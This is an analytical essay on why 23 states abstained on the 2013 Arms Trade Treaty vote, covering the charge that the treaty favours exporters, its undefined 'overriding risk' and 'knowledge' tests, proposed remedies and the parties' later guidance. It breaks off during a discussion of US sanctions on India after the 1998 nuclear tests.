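# Why States Abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty: The Charge That It Favors Exporters, and Its Lesson for AI Agreements

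## The treaty, the 2013 vote and what the abstaining states said

The Arms Trade Treaty covers international trade in conventional weapons, such as tanks, warships and rifles, as opposed to nuclear, chemical and biological arms. The United Nations General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, adopted it on 2 April 2013. No earlier treaty had set common worldwide standards for this trade, which that day's United Nations press release, *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say ‘Yes’*, valued at $70 billion a year. States that join must license their arms exports, refuse some outright, and assess the risks of the others before allowing them, but the treaty does not ban any weapon.

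Of the UN's 193 members, 154 voted for the treaty, three voted against and 23 abstained. Several of the abstaining states complained that the text favoured states that sell arms over states that buy them. Whether that complaint is fair depends largely on which decisions the treaty gives to whom.

### How the treaty works

The United Nations' *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) covers eight categories of weapon: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. The first seven come from the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a reporting scheme from 1991, so the list is nicknamed "7+1". In the treaty, "transfer" means export, import, transit, trans-shipment (a change of ship or vehicle along the way) and brokering (arranging a deal between others). The rules don't apply when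 a state sends weapons to its own forces abroad and keeps ownership of them. Ammunition and parts have separate articles. The prohibitions and the risk assessment apply to their export, but the reporting rules do not, as Abramson (2013) pointed out in *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote*.

Article 6 contains the treaty's absolute prohibitions. A state may not authorize a transfer that would violate binding UN Security Council measures, especially arms embargoes, or its own obligations under other treaties. It also may not authorize a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes. Because the article requires "knowledge", its plain wording does not prohibit a transfer when a government only suspects that the buyer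 plans to shell a town. Abramson reported that many states and experts nonetheless read the article as ruling out arms for the Syrian government of Bashar al-Assad.

Article 6 does not prohibit most sales, so the exporting government must assess them under Article 7. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell armoured vehicles to a foreign army, no embargo applies, and nobody knows of a planned atrocity. The manufacturer's government must first assess whether the vehicles would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It must also assess whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of the laws of war or human rights law, or an offence under the conventions on terrorism and organized crime that the exporting state has joined. It must take into account the risk of serious violence against women and children as well. The government then considers whether anything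 could reduce these dangers, such as a programme run jointly with the buyer. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the licence, but the treaty does not define that term.

The exporting state decides at each of these steps. It must take into account what the importing state tells it and proceed in "an objective and non-discriminatory manner", but no international office issues the licence or hears an appeal. Jo Adamson, who led the British negotiators, described the arrangement to Abramson's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, as global standards "which will be applied nationally". A refusal under Article 7 therefore rests on one government's judgment of what another government might do with the weapons.

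Importing states have fewer duties than exporting states. Article 8 requires them to give the exporter information on request, within the limits of their own laws, and to have some means of regulating imports "where necessary". They may ask the exporter about pending or granted licences. An exporting state must keep records of its licences or actual exports for at least ten years, while the treaty only encourages an importing state to record what it receives. Both must report each year on the main weapon categories, but may leave out whatever they consider commercially sensitive or a matter of national security.

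So the exporter carries most of the binding duties and also decides whether a sale goes ahead. Thomas Countryman, the chief American negotiator, saw this as "a balance between the interests of importing and exporting states". Critics thought the same articles transferred moral authority to those selling the weapons. The text gives some support to each reading, because requiring exporters to assess their customers also entitles them to judge those customers.

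### The path to the vote

The idea for the treaty began with campaigns by Nobel laureates and civil society groups in the 1990s. In 2006, seven countries (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom) brought it to the General Assembly with a resolution that asked for governments' views and set up a group of experts. The resolution passed by 153 votes to 1, with 24 abstentions and only the United States against, according to a United Nations summary of that session. The United States later supported negotiations but demanded in 2009 that they run by consensus, meaning adoption without a formal objection. At the first full conference, in July 2012, it became the first state to use that rule to block a text. In December 2012 the Assembly voted to continue negotiations, by 133 votes to none with 17 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *The Arms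 Trade Treaty* (2012). A final conference met from 18 to 28 March 2013, and on its last day Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement. Five days later the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where three states could not block it. Some of the abstaining states objected to that route.

### Counting the votes

The official roll call in the UN General Assembly's *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) shows 154 votes in favour, three against (the same three states), 23 abstentions and 13 members not voting. The abstaining states were Angola, Bahrain, Belarus, Bolivia, China, Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Fiji, India, Indonesia, Kuwait, Laos, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Qatar, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Swaziland (now Eswatini) and Yemen.

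Some accounts, including Holtom and Bromley's *Next Steps for the Arms Trade Treaty*, give the vote as 156 to 3 with 22 abstentions, while the official record still has 23 abstentions, including Angola's. Both sets of figures are defensible, and they differ because two states spoke up after the count. A UN official told *Arms Control Today* that Angola wished to change its abstention to a yes, and that Cape Verde, absent from the count, also wished to vote yes. Angola announced its change in open session that same afternoon, with its own ambassador in the chair. According to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly (2013), its delegate explained that Angola had first abstained because a treaty of such scope ought to pass by consensus, and that it now wanted to join the overwhelming majority.

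Venezuela may have wanted to abstain, but it does not belong among the 23 abstaining states. Its delegate spoke before the vote, and first reports had the country abstaining, yet the roll call has no vote beside its name. *We're all for universal equilibrium, as long as somebody else pays* (2013), from the Venezuelan news and opinion site Caracas Chronicles, reported that the government had not paid its UN dues and needed $5,113,575 to get its vote back. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, quoted in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 January 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025), a member loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach roughly two years of contributions. The explanation fits the dates. On 12 April 2013, ten days after the vote, the Secretary-General informed the Assembly in the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 12 de abril de 2013* (2013) that Venezuela and the Dominican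 Republic, which also has a blank in the roll call, had made the necessary payments.

### Sellers among the abstaining states

The trade figures do not show that the vote split arms importers from exporters, despite the complaint that the treaty favors exporters. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that tracks arms deliveries, uses five-year periods because deliveries fluctuate from year to year. *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2012* (Holtom, Bromley and colleagues, 2013) ranked the five largest exporters and the five largest importers for 2008–12, the last such period before the vote. China is on both lists. The table adds how each state voted; a dash means that the state was outside the top five.

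| State | Share of world arms exports, 2008–12 | Share of world arms imports, 2008–12 | Vote on 2 April 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | – | Yes |
| Russia | 26% | – | Abstained |
| Germany | 7% | – | Yes |
| France | 6% | – | Yes |
| China | 5% | 6% | Abstained |
| India | – | 12% | Abstained |
| Pakistan | – | 5% | Yes |
| South Korea | – | 5% | Yes |
| Singapore | – | 4% | Yes |

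Russia and China, which both abstained, together supplied almost a third of the world's exports of major weapons. India, which also abstained, was the largest importer and bought about twice as much as China, the second largest. The other three big exporters and the other three big importers voted yes, so neither exporters nor importers voted as a bloc. Gulf states also split. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia took nearly equal shares of the arms that went to the Middle East, 19 and 18 per cent, but the UAE voted for the treaty while Saudi Arabia abstained.

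The abstaining states also traded a good deal of arms with one another. Russia supplied 79 per cent of India's arms imports and 69 per cent of China's, and those two countries received half of Russia's arms exports. Belarus, a much smaller seller, delivered 15 combat aircraft to Sudan. If supplier and buyer both stayed outside the treaty, neither would have to apply the treaty's assessment to such deals. India was therefore less exposed to judgement by treaty members through its purchases from Russia than through its purchases from other suppliers. It had 175 combat aircraft on order from France, among other things, and had begun to receive maritime patrol aircraft from the United States.

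SIPRI's shares measure the volume of major weapons delivered, not the money paid, and can't be used to judge the trade in rifles. They also provide little information about most of the 23 abstaining states. Fiji, Laos, Kuwait, Sri Lanka and many of the others were mainly buyers, so "importer" is a fair label for them. But the label obscures that a few of the abstaining states mattered far more to the arms trade than the rest. Peru's delegate, who had voted yes, said that afternoon that the abstentions were few but came from major players, and that the treaty would change nothing if the big producers and importers of weapons stayed out of it.

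### What they objected to

Delegations at the UN can put their reasons for a vote on record in a short speech called an explanation of vote. Bolivia, Russia, Ecuador and Sudan gave theirs before the vote, and India, Egypt, Belarus and China gave theirs after it. Cuba, Indonesia and Nicaragua also made their objections known. The table lists the main published objections. It includes Angola because Angola explained in an afternoon speech why it had abstained that morning.

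| State | Stated objection | Source |
|---|---|---|
| India | The treaty does not ban transfers to unauthorized non-state actors, that is, armed groups without a government's authority | Holtom and Bromley |
| Russia | The same missing ban; adoption by vote when the outcome should have rested on consensus | Holtom and Bromley |
| China | Adoption of a multilateral arms control treaty by majority vote | Holtom and Bromley |
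| Indonesia | The treaty favours exporting over importing states | United Nations |
| Cuba | The treaty favours exporting over importing states | United Nations |
| Ecuador | The treaty favours exporting over importing states | United Nations |
| Bolivia | The treaty protects the economic interests of the arms industry and puts profit before human suffering | United Nations |
| Nicaragua | The silence on non-state actors is dangerous; the arming of such groups in the 1980s cost the country tens of thousands of lives | United Nations |
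| Angola (later changed to yes) | Adoption without consensus; no clear provisions on arms for non-state actors or on the right to defend territorial integrity | UN General Assembly |

In its speech, China objected only to the procedure. Earlier in the negotiations, it had opposed covering small arms and ammunition and requiring states to refuse exports on human rights grounds. By March 2013, according to Holtom and Bromley, it appeared to accept the draft, but it would not accept the precedent of adopting an arms control treaty by majority vote. China's abstention, one of 23, therefore does not count as a protest against exporters' privileges. China was the only state among both the top five arms exporters and the top five arms importers.

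India's abstention is harder to explain. Its main demand throughout the talks was protection for defence cooperation agreements (standing arrangements between governments on supply, production or training), and the final text has a clause on them. India still abstained, in a speech so strongly worded that Holtom and Bromley thought it had come close to voting no. Apart from the point about non-state actors, they found little of substance in the speech to explain the strong wording. Part of the explanation may be that India doubted the clause would give it much protection.

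The critics' objections seem to conflict, since some thought the treaty too lax and North Korea thought it too strict, but all of them objected to the discretion it left to exporters. Bolivia thought the treaty would stop too few sales to worry the arms industry. Nicaragua, Russia and India wanted a further prohibition that would have stopped exporters from arming rebels. North Korea, which voted no, objected to exporters judging their customers' human rights records, so it feared too many refusals. An exporter that makes its own assessments can refuse a government it dislikes, and where no specific prohibition applies, it can also approve a shipment to an armed group it favours.

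Some states that voted for the treaty also raised this objection. Pakistan told the Assembly that the treaty omitted important definitions, that exporters could use the gaps to get around its provisions, and that it had no clear mechanism to hold them to account if they flouted their new responsibilities. Morocco called the text the best that could be achieved, though it had comments on the treaty's balance and reminded exporting states that they bore a particular responsibility to apply it justly and transparently. Since Pakistan voted in favour and China abstained, the speeches are a better guide than the roll call to which states believed that the treaty favoured exporters.

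Sweden's delegate, who supported the treaty, regretted that some participants called the result unbalanced and said that a measure of its balance was that nobody was entirely satisfied. This is a reasonable account of how negotiators reach compromises, but an inadequate reply to the charge that the treaty favors exporters, because a text can disappoint everyone and still leave all the important decisions to one side. Liechtenstein would have liked a clearer risk test and Guatemala wider rules on ammunition, but their disappointment has no bearing on whether Indonesia's or Cuba's objections were valid.

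### Five questions that define a suppliers' charter

Critics call an agreement a "suppliers' charter" when it formally applies to all states but leaves judgement, freedom and advantage with those that supply the controlled goods. The label is too vague to test, but the objections raised in 2013 can be sorted into five questions that could have different answers.

1. Who judges? Under the Arms Trade Treaty the exporting state does, with its own commercial and political interests in the sale. An agreement comes closer to a suppliers' charter the vaguer the criteria are and the less anyone can review the verdict. North Korea's complaint belongs here, and so does Pakistan's about missing definitions.

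2. Do suppliers treat like buyers alike? Two importing states may have similar records and get different answers because one is an ally. The treaty requires non-discrimination in words. The question is whether a state that an exporter has turned down could do anything with those words.

3. Who pays for a refusal? A buyer may have signed a contract and planned its forces around the equipment before the supplier changes its mind. If the supplier owes nothing, the whole cost falls on the buyer. This was more than an importers' grievance: France, the fourth-largest exporter, told the Assembly that concerns about the predictability of contracts and defence cooperation agreements were "well grounded".

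4. Whose duties and interests does the text serve? This covers what each side must do, and also what the drafters left out. Bolivia's remark about profit falls under this heading, as does the missing ban on arming non-state actors, since a government that arms rebels abroad keeps a freedom that the government facing those rebels would dearly like it to lose.

5. Who decides the rules? A text that suppliers wrote, or that passed over the objections of those it affects, might deserve suspicion even if its articles look fair. China's objection bears on this question alone. It comes from a large supplier, though, which is a warning against assuming that complaints about procedure always come from the weak.

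The questions apply to any agreement over goods that few states can make and many want, including advanced AI chips. Answering them requires a comparison with the situation before the treaty, when an exporting state could already refuse a sale for almost any reason, or without giving one. The discretion that exporters have under the treaty therefore does not by itself show that the treaty favors them. A critic has to show either that the treaty increased that discretion, perhaps by giving political refusals legal legitimacy, or that it promised to restrain exporters and failed to.

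Adamson, a leading negotiator for Britain, said that Britain already decided export requests case by case against a set of criteria, and that the treaty would build on this practice rather than change it. Countryman, a leading negotiator for the United States, personally believed that his country would not need to change any law, policy or procedure. A supporter could take these remarks as signs that the treaty requires other states to meet a standard that responsible exporters already meet. Cuba or Indonesia could just as well take them as confirming the complaint that the treaty favors exporters, since two of its most prominent backers expected it to require almost no change from them.

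## Vague criteria and who applies them

How much the treaty demands of an exporter depends on a few phrases in Articles 6 and 7, above all "knowledge" and "overriding risk", and the treaty defines neither. Critics in 2013 thought this allowed exporters to pass political judgments in legal language. Put into steps, their argument runs:

1. The criteria for refusing an export contain undefined terms.
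2. The exporting state alone applies them.
3. Nobody outside that state reviews its decision.
4. So an exporting state can bend the criteria to political ends, by refusing a government it dislikes or supplying one it favours.

Each premise matters more because of the other. Outsiders could check an exporter's decision against exact terms even without a formal review, and a court that reviewed those decisions would gradually give vague terms a meaning, much as national courts have done with "reasonable."

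### How sure an exporter must be

Article 6(3) prohibits a government from transferring arms if it has "knowledge" that the buyer would use them to commit atrocities, but does not specify how sure the government must be. *Breaking New Ground*, a 2014 study by the Geneva research institute Small Arms Survey, traces the wording to draft articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. Under those articles, a state shares responsibility for another state's wrongful act if it assisted "with knowledge of the circumstances", and the commentary requires it to be aware of them. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, similarly defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events.

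Governments then offered their own definitions of "knowledge". In October 2013 Switzerland circulated a model declaration under which a state has knowledge once it holds reliable information that gives it "substantial grounds" for believing that the buyer would commit the crimes. Small Arms Survey considered this a higher standard than awareness. It is higher because the information must be reliable, but it also seems lower in one respect, because a government can have substantial grounds for believing something without being certain of it. Russia read "knowledge" as "reliable knowledge", which also requires reliability but does not treat substantial grounds for belief as enough.

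Suppose two aid organizations report that the buyer's air force bombed hospitals, and the buyer denies it. A ministry that follows the Swiss declaration might have to stop a sale of bombs because of those reports, while one that follows Russia could wait for its own intelligence service to confirm them. If the service never investigates, the ministry never gains the knowledge that would require it to refuse the sale. Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist* (2026), a guide from a coalition of campaign groups, treats a risk assessment as an implicit duty under Article 6 as well as an explicit one under Article 7. Under that reading, a government could not stay within the law by failing to investigate, but Article 6 itself does not mention an assessment.

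The list of crimes also differs between exporters, because it includes "other war crimes" only as defined in agreements that the exporting state has joined. The difference matters most in civil wars. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions protects people in those wars, but the treaty does not mention it, and the Conventions' "grave breaches" provisions apply to wars between states. Switzerland told the UN General Assembly that it understood "other war crimes" to cover serious violations of Common Article 3, and Ireland shared that understanding. Switzerland added that the longer lists in the 1977 Additional Protocols and the Rome Statute apply only to states that have joined those agreements. Two exporters with the same information about a rebel province could therefore have different duties.

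The crimes themselves, however, are not vague. The Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, list their grave breaches, and international tribunals have applied the law of war crimes and genocide for decades. The United States, which had reason to want a predictable rule, called Article 6 a clear standard and said that its third paragraph extended existing law. An exporter can much more easily claim that it did not know an attack on civilians was coming than that it did not understand what such an attack is.

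### From assessment to refusal

Most sales pass Article 6, so exporters exercise most of their discretion under Article 7. The exporter first assesses what the arms could do, using criteria that vary considerably in precision. The terrorism criterion is fairly exact because it covers only offences under conventions that the exporting state has joined. This makes it narrower than the equivalent rule in other arms export agreements, but it provides a fixed reference even though states have never agreed on a general definition of terrorism. The criterion on "serious" violations of human rights law is less exact. Small Arms Survey found no settled international definition of the term, although lawyers usually consider which right the violation concerns and how widespread it is.

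"Peace and security" is the criterion most open to interpretation. A government can argue that almost any sale to an ally contributes to peace and that almost any sale to a rival undermines it. Supporters of the treaty evidently see the problem too, since Control Arms has published its own interpretations of six of the article's phrases, including "peace and security", "contribute to or undermine" and "commit or facilitate".

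The exporter must then consider whether anything could lower the risk, and it decides how much to trust the buyer's promises. It might accept a written assurance from one government and reject the same assurance from another, perhaps with good reason, since some governments keep their promises better than others.

The exporter then asks whether an "overriding risk" remains. No earlier arms control agreement had used the phrase. Comparable agreements refer to a "clear" risk or to "likely" misuse, so the test is how large the danger is. "Overriding" suggests a comparison with something else, which the treaty does not identify. Most of the states that raised the point during the negotiations wanted to replace the word with "substantial". The United States strongly supported keeping it, because it wanted the treaty to recognize that some transfers "enhance, rather than undermine, peace and security".

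| State | Its understanding of "overriding risk" | What the exporter has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | A substantial risk | Whether the danger is large enough |
| Switzerland | Harm is more likely to happen than not | Whether the probability exceeds one half |
| United States | A risk that outweighs the possible benefits to peace and security | Harm against benefit |
| Liechtenstein | A risk judged only by the negative consequences the article lists | Harm alone, without other interests |

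The article gives the American reading some support. Its opening paragraph requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms would "contribute to or undermine" peace and security, and the word "contribute" would serve little purpose if only harms counted. But the paragraph on refusal refers to an overriding risk of "any of the negative consequences", which suggests that a single harm could be enough. Both the American and the Liechtenstein positions are therefore defensible from the text.

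Liechtenstein's delegate tried to settle the matter by comparing the treaty's six official language versions, which have equal legal authority. He conceded that the English word was somewhat vague, but noted that the French version had "preponderant risk", the Spanish "manifest risk" and the Russian, as far as he knew, "significant risk". He concluded that exporters should consider only the listed harms.

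The United Nations later corrected two of the three translations he had relied on. The Spanish text now has "preponderant", like the French, and the Russian has a word that Small Arms Survey translated as "absolute". The Arabic has "high risk" and the Chinese "overriding risk, above all risks". The corrections weaken his argument but do not quite defeat it. He had accepted the French wording as clear, so the Spanish still supports him, but "preponderant" comes from a Latin verb for weighing and hardly rules out weighing other things. The Russian wording now weakens the case for a low threshold. A ministry working in Russian could approve a sale that one working in Arabic would refuse, if the risk were high but not absolute.

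The negotiators left this important word undefined, and Small Arms Survey gave several reasons for the treaty's general lack of detail. States regulate arms in different ways, and some exporters wanted to limit their obligations to what they already did, which fits the critics' suspicions. But small states that export nothing were also wary of detail because they feared having to spend scarce money on elaborate controls they did not need.

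### One purchase, two exporters

A hypothetical case shows how widely interpretations of the test can vary. A government fighting insurgents in a border province wants to buy 60 armoured vehicles. Two years ago, soldiers from one of its brigades fired on a crowd and killed nine people. A court convicted two officers, but their commander kept his post. The government applies to two exporters, Northland and Eastland, and promises each that it will keep the vehicles away from that brigade and admit inspectors.

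No embargo applies and neither exporter knows of a planned atrocity, so Article 6 does not forbid the sale. Both then assess the sale under Article 7 using the same reports, and both estimate a 40 per cent chance that soldiers will use some of the vehicles in a serious violation of human rights law during the vehicles' years of service. They think the promises and inspections would lower this to 30 per cent.

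Northland follows the Swiss declaration and grants the licence because harm is less likely than not. Eastland follows New Zealand and asks whether the risk is substantial. It judges that a three-in-ten chance of helping to kill civilians is substantial by any ordinary use of the word, so it refuses. The two states agree on every fact, and neither has acted in bad faith.

On the American reading, the exporter would have to consider not only the 30 per cent risk but also how many villagers the vehicles might protect from the insurgents. It could approve the sale at a 60 per cent risk if the insurgents were massacring people and the army had no other way to reach them, or refuse it at 10 per cent if the war was nearly over. The Swiss rule has the opposite weakness, because it compares probabilities and ignores how bad the harm would be. Applied literally, it would permit a sale with a 10 per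 cent chance of contributing to a massacre and forbid one with a 60 per cent chance of contributing to a far smaller violation.

Agreeing on the threshold would not end the disagreement either. Northland might take the convictions as evidence that the army punishes its criminals, while Eastland might take the commander's survival as evidence that it protects them. Both inferences are reasonable, and the choice between them could easily move the estimate from 30 per cent to 55.

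Now suppose that Northland is the buyer's ally and Eastland is allied with the buyer's neighbour. The paperwork could look exactly the same. The critics' best point is that the criteria, though they do not make an exporter biased, make bias very hard to prove, because an exporter acting in good faith can reach the same decision.

The case also exposes a flaw in the argument, because Article 7 sets out when an exporter must refuse a sale, but nothing in the treaty requires an exporter to sell. Eastland could have turned the buyer down without any assessment, as it could before the treaty. The preamble leaves states free to adopt additional measures, and the American delegate told the UN General Assembly that the treaty set "a floor — not a ceiling" for national policy. If the parties agreed that "overriding" meant "above 25 per cent", Northland would have to cancel its sale, but Eastland would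 still be free to refuse.

So vague terms matter legally for sales that an exporter wants to approve, such as Northland's. They add little to an exporter's power to refuse a sale, but they may give it a better excuse. Before the treaty, Eastland's refusal would have looked like ordinary diplomacy. Now Eastland can present it as a finding, under a treaty most states voted for, that the buyer's army is likely to commit serious crimes. A buyer that values its reputation could mind that finding more than the loss of 60 vehicles.

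### Who takes part, and who can object

The premise that the exporter decides alone is true of the final decision but less true of the work before it. Importing states can supply information, for instance. The ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Chair’s Report to CSP12* (2026), on a March 2026 meeting of the treaty's parties, describes how some governments share the work internally. Chile has a commission of defence and foreign policy officials, lawyers and people who know the industry. In South Africa, several levels of government assess exports and politicians make the decision.

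The European Union goes furthest in involving other states. Its members must apply eight common criteria, and they refuse exports when there is a "clear risk". This threshold is separate from the treaty's, which is an "overriding" risk. Members consult one another about refusals and record them in a confidential database, but each government still issues its own licences. This cooperation makes it harder for one member to act on a private grudge, but it does very little for a refused buyer, because the other members are also potential suppliers, the buyer cannot read the database, and every other government learns of the refusal.

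A state that objects to an exporter's decision has few ways to challenge it. Article 19 of the treaty requires parties to consult when they disagree over its interpretation or application. They may also try negotiation, mediation, conciliation, a court or arbitration, but only if both sides consent, so an exporter that refuses to supply arms can also refuse any of these steps. A buyer that has not joined the treaty cannot use the article, so the states that complained most about unreviewed decisions gave up even this limited remedy if they stayed out.

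The Conference of States Parties, the regular meeting of the treaty's members, has wider powers than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Article 17 requires it to review how the treaty is working, adopt recommendations and "consider issues arising from the interpretation of this Treaty". It could therefore discuss what "overriding" means. But it cannot overturn a licence or order one, and a general discussion of the word would not establish whether an exporter had treated a particular buyer fairly.

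National courts offer a stronger form of review in some countries. At the March 2026 meeting, several delegations mentioned that judges can examine licences their governments have granted. This is a useful check on Northland, but it doesn't help the customer Eastland refused. A court that examines approvals has no reason to examine a refusal, and few governments would want to argue for their weapons purchases before a foreign judge.

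Defenders of the treaty can reply that it limits exporters' discretion by requiring them to act in "an objective and non-discriminatory manner". This duty is binding and appears twice, in Article 5 for the treaty as a whole and in Article 7 for each assessment. A minister would breach it, for example, by recording an "overriding risk" after writing in the file that the buyer posed no particular risk but had voted against the exporter's wishes at the UN. But discrimination is hard to prove, because a buyer would need to know how the exporter had assessed comparable buyers, and governments rarely publish their assessments. Small Arms Survey itself described the duty as general, "even subjective". It probably constrains officials who want to apply the treaty honestly more than those who don't.

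### Four remedies the negotiators did not adopt

Several abstaining states proposed limits on the exporter's discretion. Indonesia wanted an independent panel. Nicaragua asked for measurable criteria and an appeal procedure. Egypt wanted exporters to use UN resolutions as benchmarks. The treaty includes none of these. Each would have left less to the exporter's judgment, but someone would still have had to make judgments.

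Egypt's idea is the easiest to test, because the treaty already contains a version of it. Article 6 forbids transfers that would violate a Security Council arms embargo. An official can look up whether an embargo exists, so political preference has little influence at that point, but it does have influence earlier, when the Council votes. Sudan objected to relying on the Council. It had a stake in the matter, since a Council embargo had covered all the parties to the war in Darfur, including the Sudanese government, since 2005. Its objection still has force, because each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto, and four of them (the United States, Russia, France and China) supplied about two thirds of the world's major arms exports in the five years before the vote. A benchmark set by the Council would move the judgment from one exporter to a group in which the largest exporters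 can each block a decision.

By April 2013 Russia and China had vetoed three draft Security Council resolutions on the war in Syria, and the Council had imposed no arms embargo on the Assad government. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, had condemned that government by a large majority. An exporter applying Egypt's benchmark would have found no objection to arming Assad in the Council's record, but would have found one in the Assembly's. Choosing which body counted would therefore have been the political decision. The Assembly is a better forum for importers because they outnumber exporters there, but its members also protect friendly governments.

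Even so, if the UN made these political decisions, they would be public, the accused government could answer them, and all exporters would receive the same instruction. Sudan knew who had voted for its embargo, whereas a buyer that Eastland turns down may never learn the reason. But a collective decision also leaves the buyer no alternative supplier. When Eastland refused to sell, the buyer could still turn to Northland, which a Council embargo would have prevented.

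Indonesia's panel would face the same trade-off if its verdicts bound every exporter, and it would need information that exporters guard closely. Much of what a ministry knows about a foreign army comes from spies and diplomats. An exporter could withhold this material, leaving the panel without the main evidence, or choose which parts to share and so keep much of its influence. States would also fight over who sat on the panel. Still, fixed terms and members from several regions could make a panel less partial than a single seller with money at stake. An advisory panel might not need an amendment, because Article 17 allows the Conference to consider setting up subsidiary bodies that would improve the treaty's functioning. An exporter could reject the panel's opinions but would have to explain why in public.

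Under Nicaragua's appeal procedure, a buyer could win its appeal and still not get the arms, because the treaty obliges exporters to refuse some sales but never to make one. Suppose Eastland's customer appeals and the appeal body finds the risk well below any sensible threshold. Eastland is no longer obliged to refuse, but it is still entitled to. Guaranteeing the buyer its vehicles would have required a duty to sell, which no exporter would have accepted and which would be odd in a treaty meant to reduce suffering. An appeal could clear the buyer's name, which answers the complaint about reputation. The procedure would probably do more against reckless approvals, if a neighbouring state could appeal them.

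Measurable criteria are more promising, though importers might regret getting them. An exporter could count convictions of soldiers for abuses, or check whether the buyer reports its military spending. States would argue over which indicators to include and who should collect the figures, but they would do so before anyone knew which sale would depend on the result, which makes it harder to aim a rule at a particular government. A forerunner of the treaty, the code that a group of Nobel Peace laureates proposed in 1997, required buyers to meet set standards on democracy, human rights and openness about military spending. According to Small Arms Survey, governments and campaigners came to see it as too ambitious, mainly because a state that failed any one standard would have faced what amounted to an embargo. Later drafts assessed exports case by case. Several of the states that abstained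 in 2013 would have done badly under the laureates' code, and the vague test they complained about is more lenient toward them.

### What the parties have clarified since

Since the treaty took effect in December 2014, the parties have worked on its terms almost entirely through voluntary guidance. In 2018 the Conference welcomed a list, included in the ATT Secretariat's *Tools and Guidelines*, of reference documents that exporters could consult when assessing risk, and it updated the list a year later. The list helps a small ministry find evidence about a buyer, but it does not establish how much evidence of risk should rule out an export.

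Four years after the treaty took effect, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) study *Prohibitions and Export Assessment* recommended a transparent threshold for refusing exports. The parties' response was more modest. At their tenth conference, in August 2024, they endorsed the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty* (2024). Its summary describes it as a "living" tool and a picture of how the parties approach the two articles. Such a picture can help an official who has never handled an application, but it can include both New Zealand's and Switzerland's readings without choosing between them.

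Thirteen years after the vote, the treaty's parties were still discussing the problem that the abstaining states had raised. At a meeting in March 2026, delegations stressed that there was "no standardized approach" to risk assessment, and that each state's system should reflect its own character and capacity. They named the place of political considerations as one difficulty.

Some delegations at the meeting wanted states to be more open about how they reach decisions. Others proposed measurable indicators, but unlike those Nicaragua had requested, these would measure the exporters, for example by recording whether a state has written the treaty into its law, set up a system for assessing risk and documented its decisions. An exporter could meet every indicator and still interpret "overriding" however it liked. Documentation would still help, because a reviewer could examine it if one were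 ever established.

According to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), the parties at the most recent conference, in August 2026, endorsed further guidance on Article 7(4), the duty to take account of violence against women and children. That paragraph needed attention because an exporter must consider such violence but need not refuse a sale because of it unless it also amounts to one of the harms listed at the start of the article. On Articles 6 and 7 as a whole, the conference did not adopt a common threshold for refusal, but it encouraged its working group to continue its work and invited states to raise problems.

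Agreement may become harder to reach as more states join the treaty. It had 110 parties in mid-2021, when SIPRI (2021) reviewed its rules on risk assessment, and 118 by August 2026. The parties could define "overriding risk" by amending the treaty, which they have been able to do every three years since the end of 2020. If they cannot reach consensus, three quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment. If all 91 parties at the August conference had voted, 69 votes would have been enough. But an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so an exporter that preferred a looser meaning could keep using it.

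## Refusing one buyer what another is sold

An exporter can give the same written reasons for refusing a sale whether it has honest doubts about the buyer or a grudge against it, so a buyer that suspects a grudge has to look at what the exporter sells to others. A denial is discriminatory when the exporter supplies similar arms to another buyer whose record on the stated criterion is no better, because the criterion then doesn't explain the denial. Suppose Eastland refuses to sell armoured vehicles to one government, saying that its soldiers fired on a crowd, but in the same year sells them to an ally whose soldiers did the same. Unless Eastland can point to some other difference between the two governments, the shooting can't be its only reason for the refusal.

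Many refusals that anger a buyer do not meet this test. If Eastland refuses arms to every government whose soldiers fire on crowds, a refused buyer may think the rule too strict, and may be right, but Eastland has not singled that buyer out.

An exporter can also supply an ally that its own criterion should have ruled out. People easily confuse this fault with discriminatory denial, because the evidence for both is that the exporter refused one buyer and supplied another with a similar record. But the remedies are opposite. The refused buyer wants Eastland to sell to it as well, while anyone worried about the crowds wants Eastland to stop selling to its ally. Proof that exporters favor their allies casts doubt on their stated reasons, but it doesn't show that the refused buyer should get its vehicles.

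### What Indian officials remembered

In March 2013, a day before the final conference was due to adopt the draft treaty, the Deccan Herald reported that Indian officials feared exporters might stop supplying arms or spare parts on some pretext just when India needed them most, as had happened during the Kargil war. India and Pakistan fought that war in the mountains of Kashmir from May to July 1999. The newspaper did not name the supplier or the parts, but the best-known restrictions of those years were American and had been in place for a year when the fighting began.

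India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. The Glenn Amendment, an American law, required the president to end arms sales, military export licences and military financing to any state that set off a nuclear device, except the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes. The ban affected equipment that India already owned. The navy's Sea King helicopters came from Britain but contained American parts, and a shortage of spares grounded some of them. American companies also had to stop work on India's Light Combat Aircraft, which was to have a General Electric engine and flight controls developed with Lockheed Martin. President George W. Bush lifted the restrictions in September 2001.

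This was a serious loss for a country at war, but it was not discriminatory denial as defined above, because the law named a criterion and India met it. The same law applied to Pakistan when it tested its own devices on 28 and 30 May 1998.

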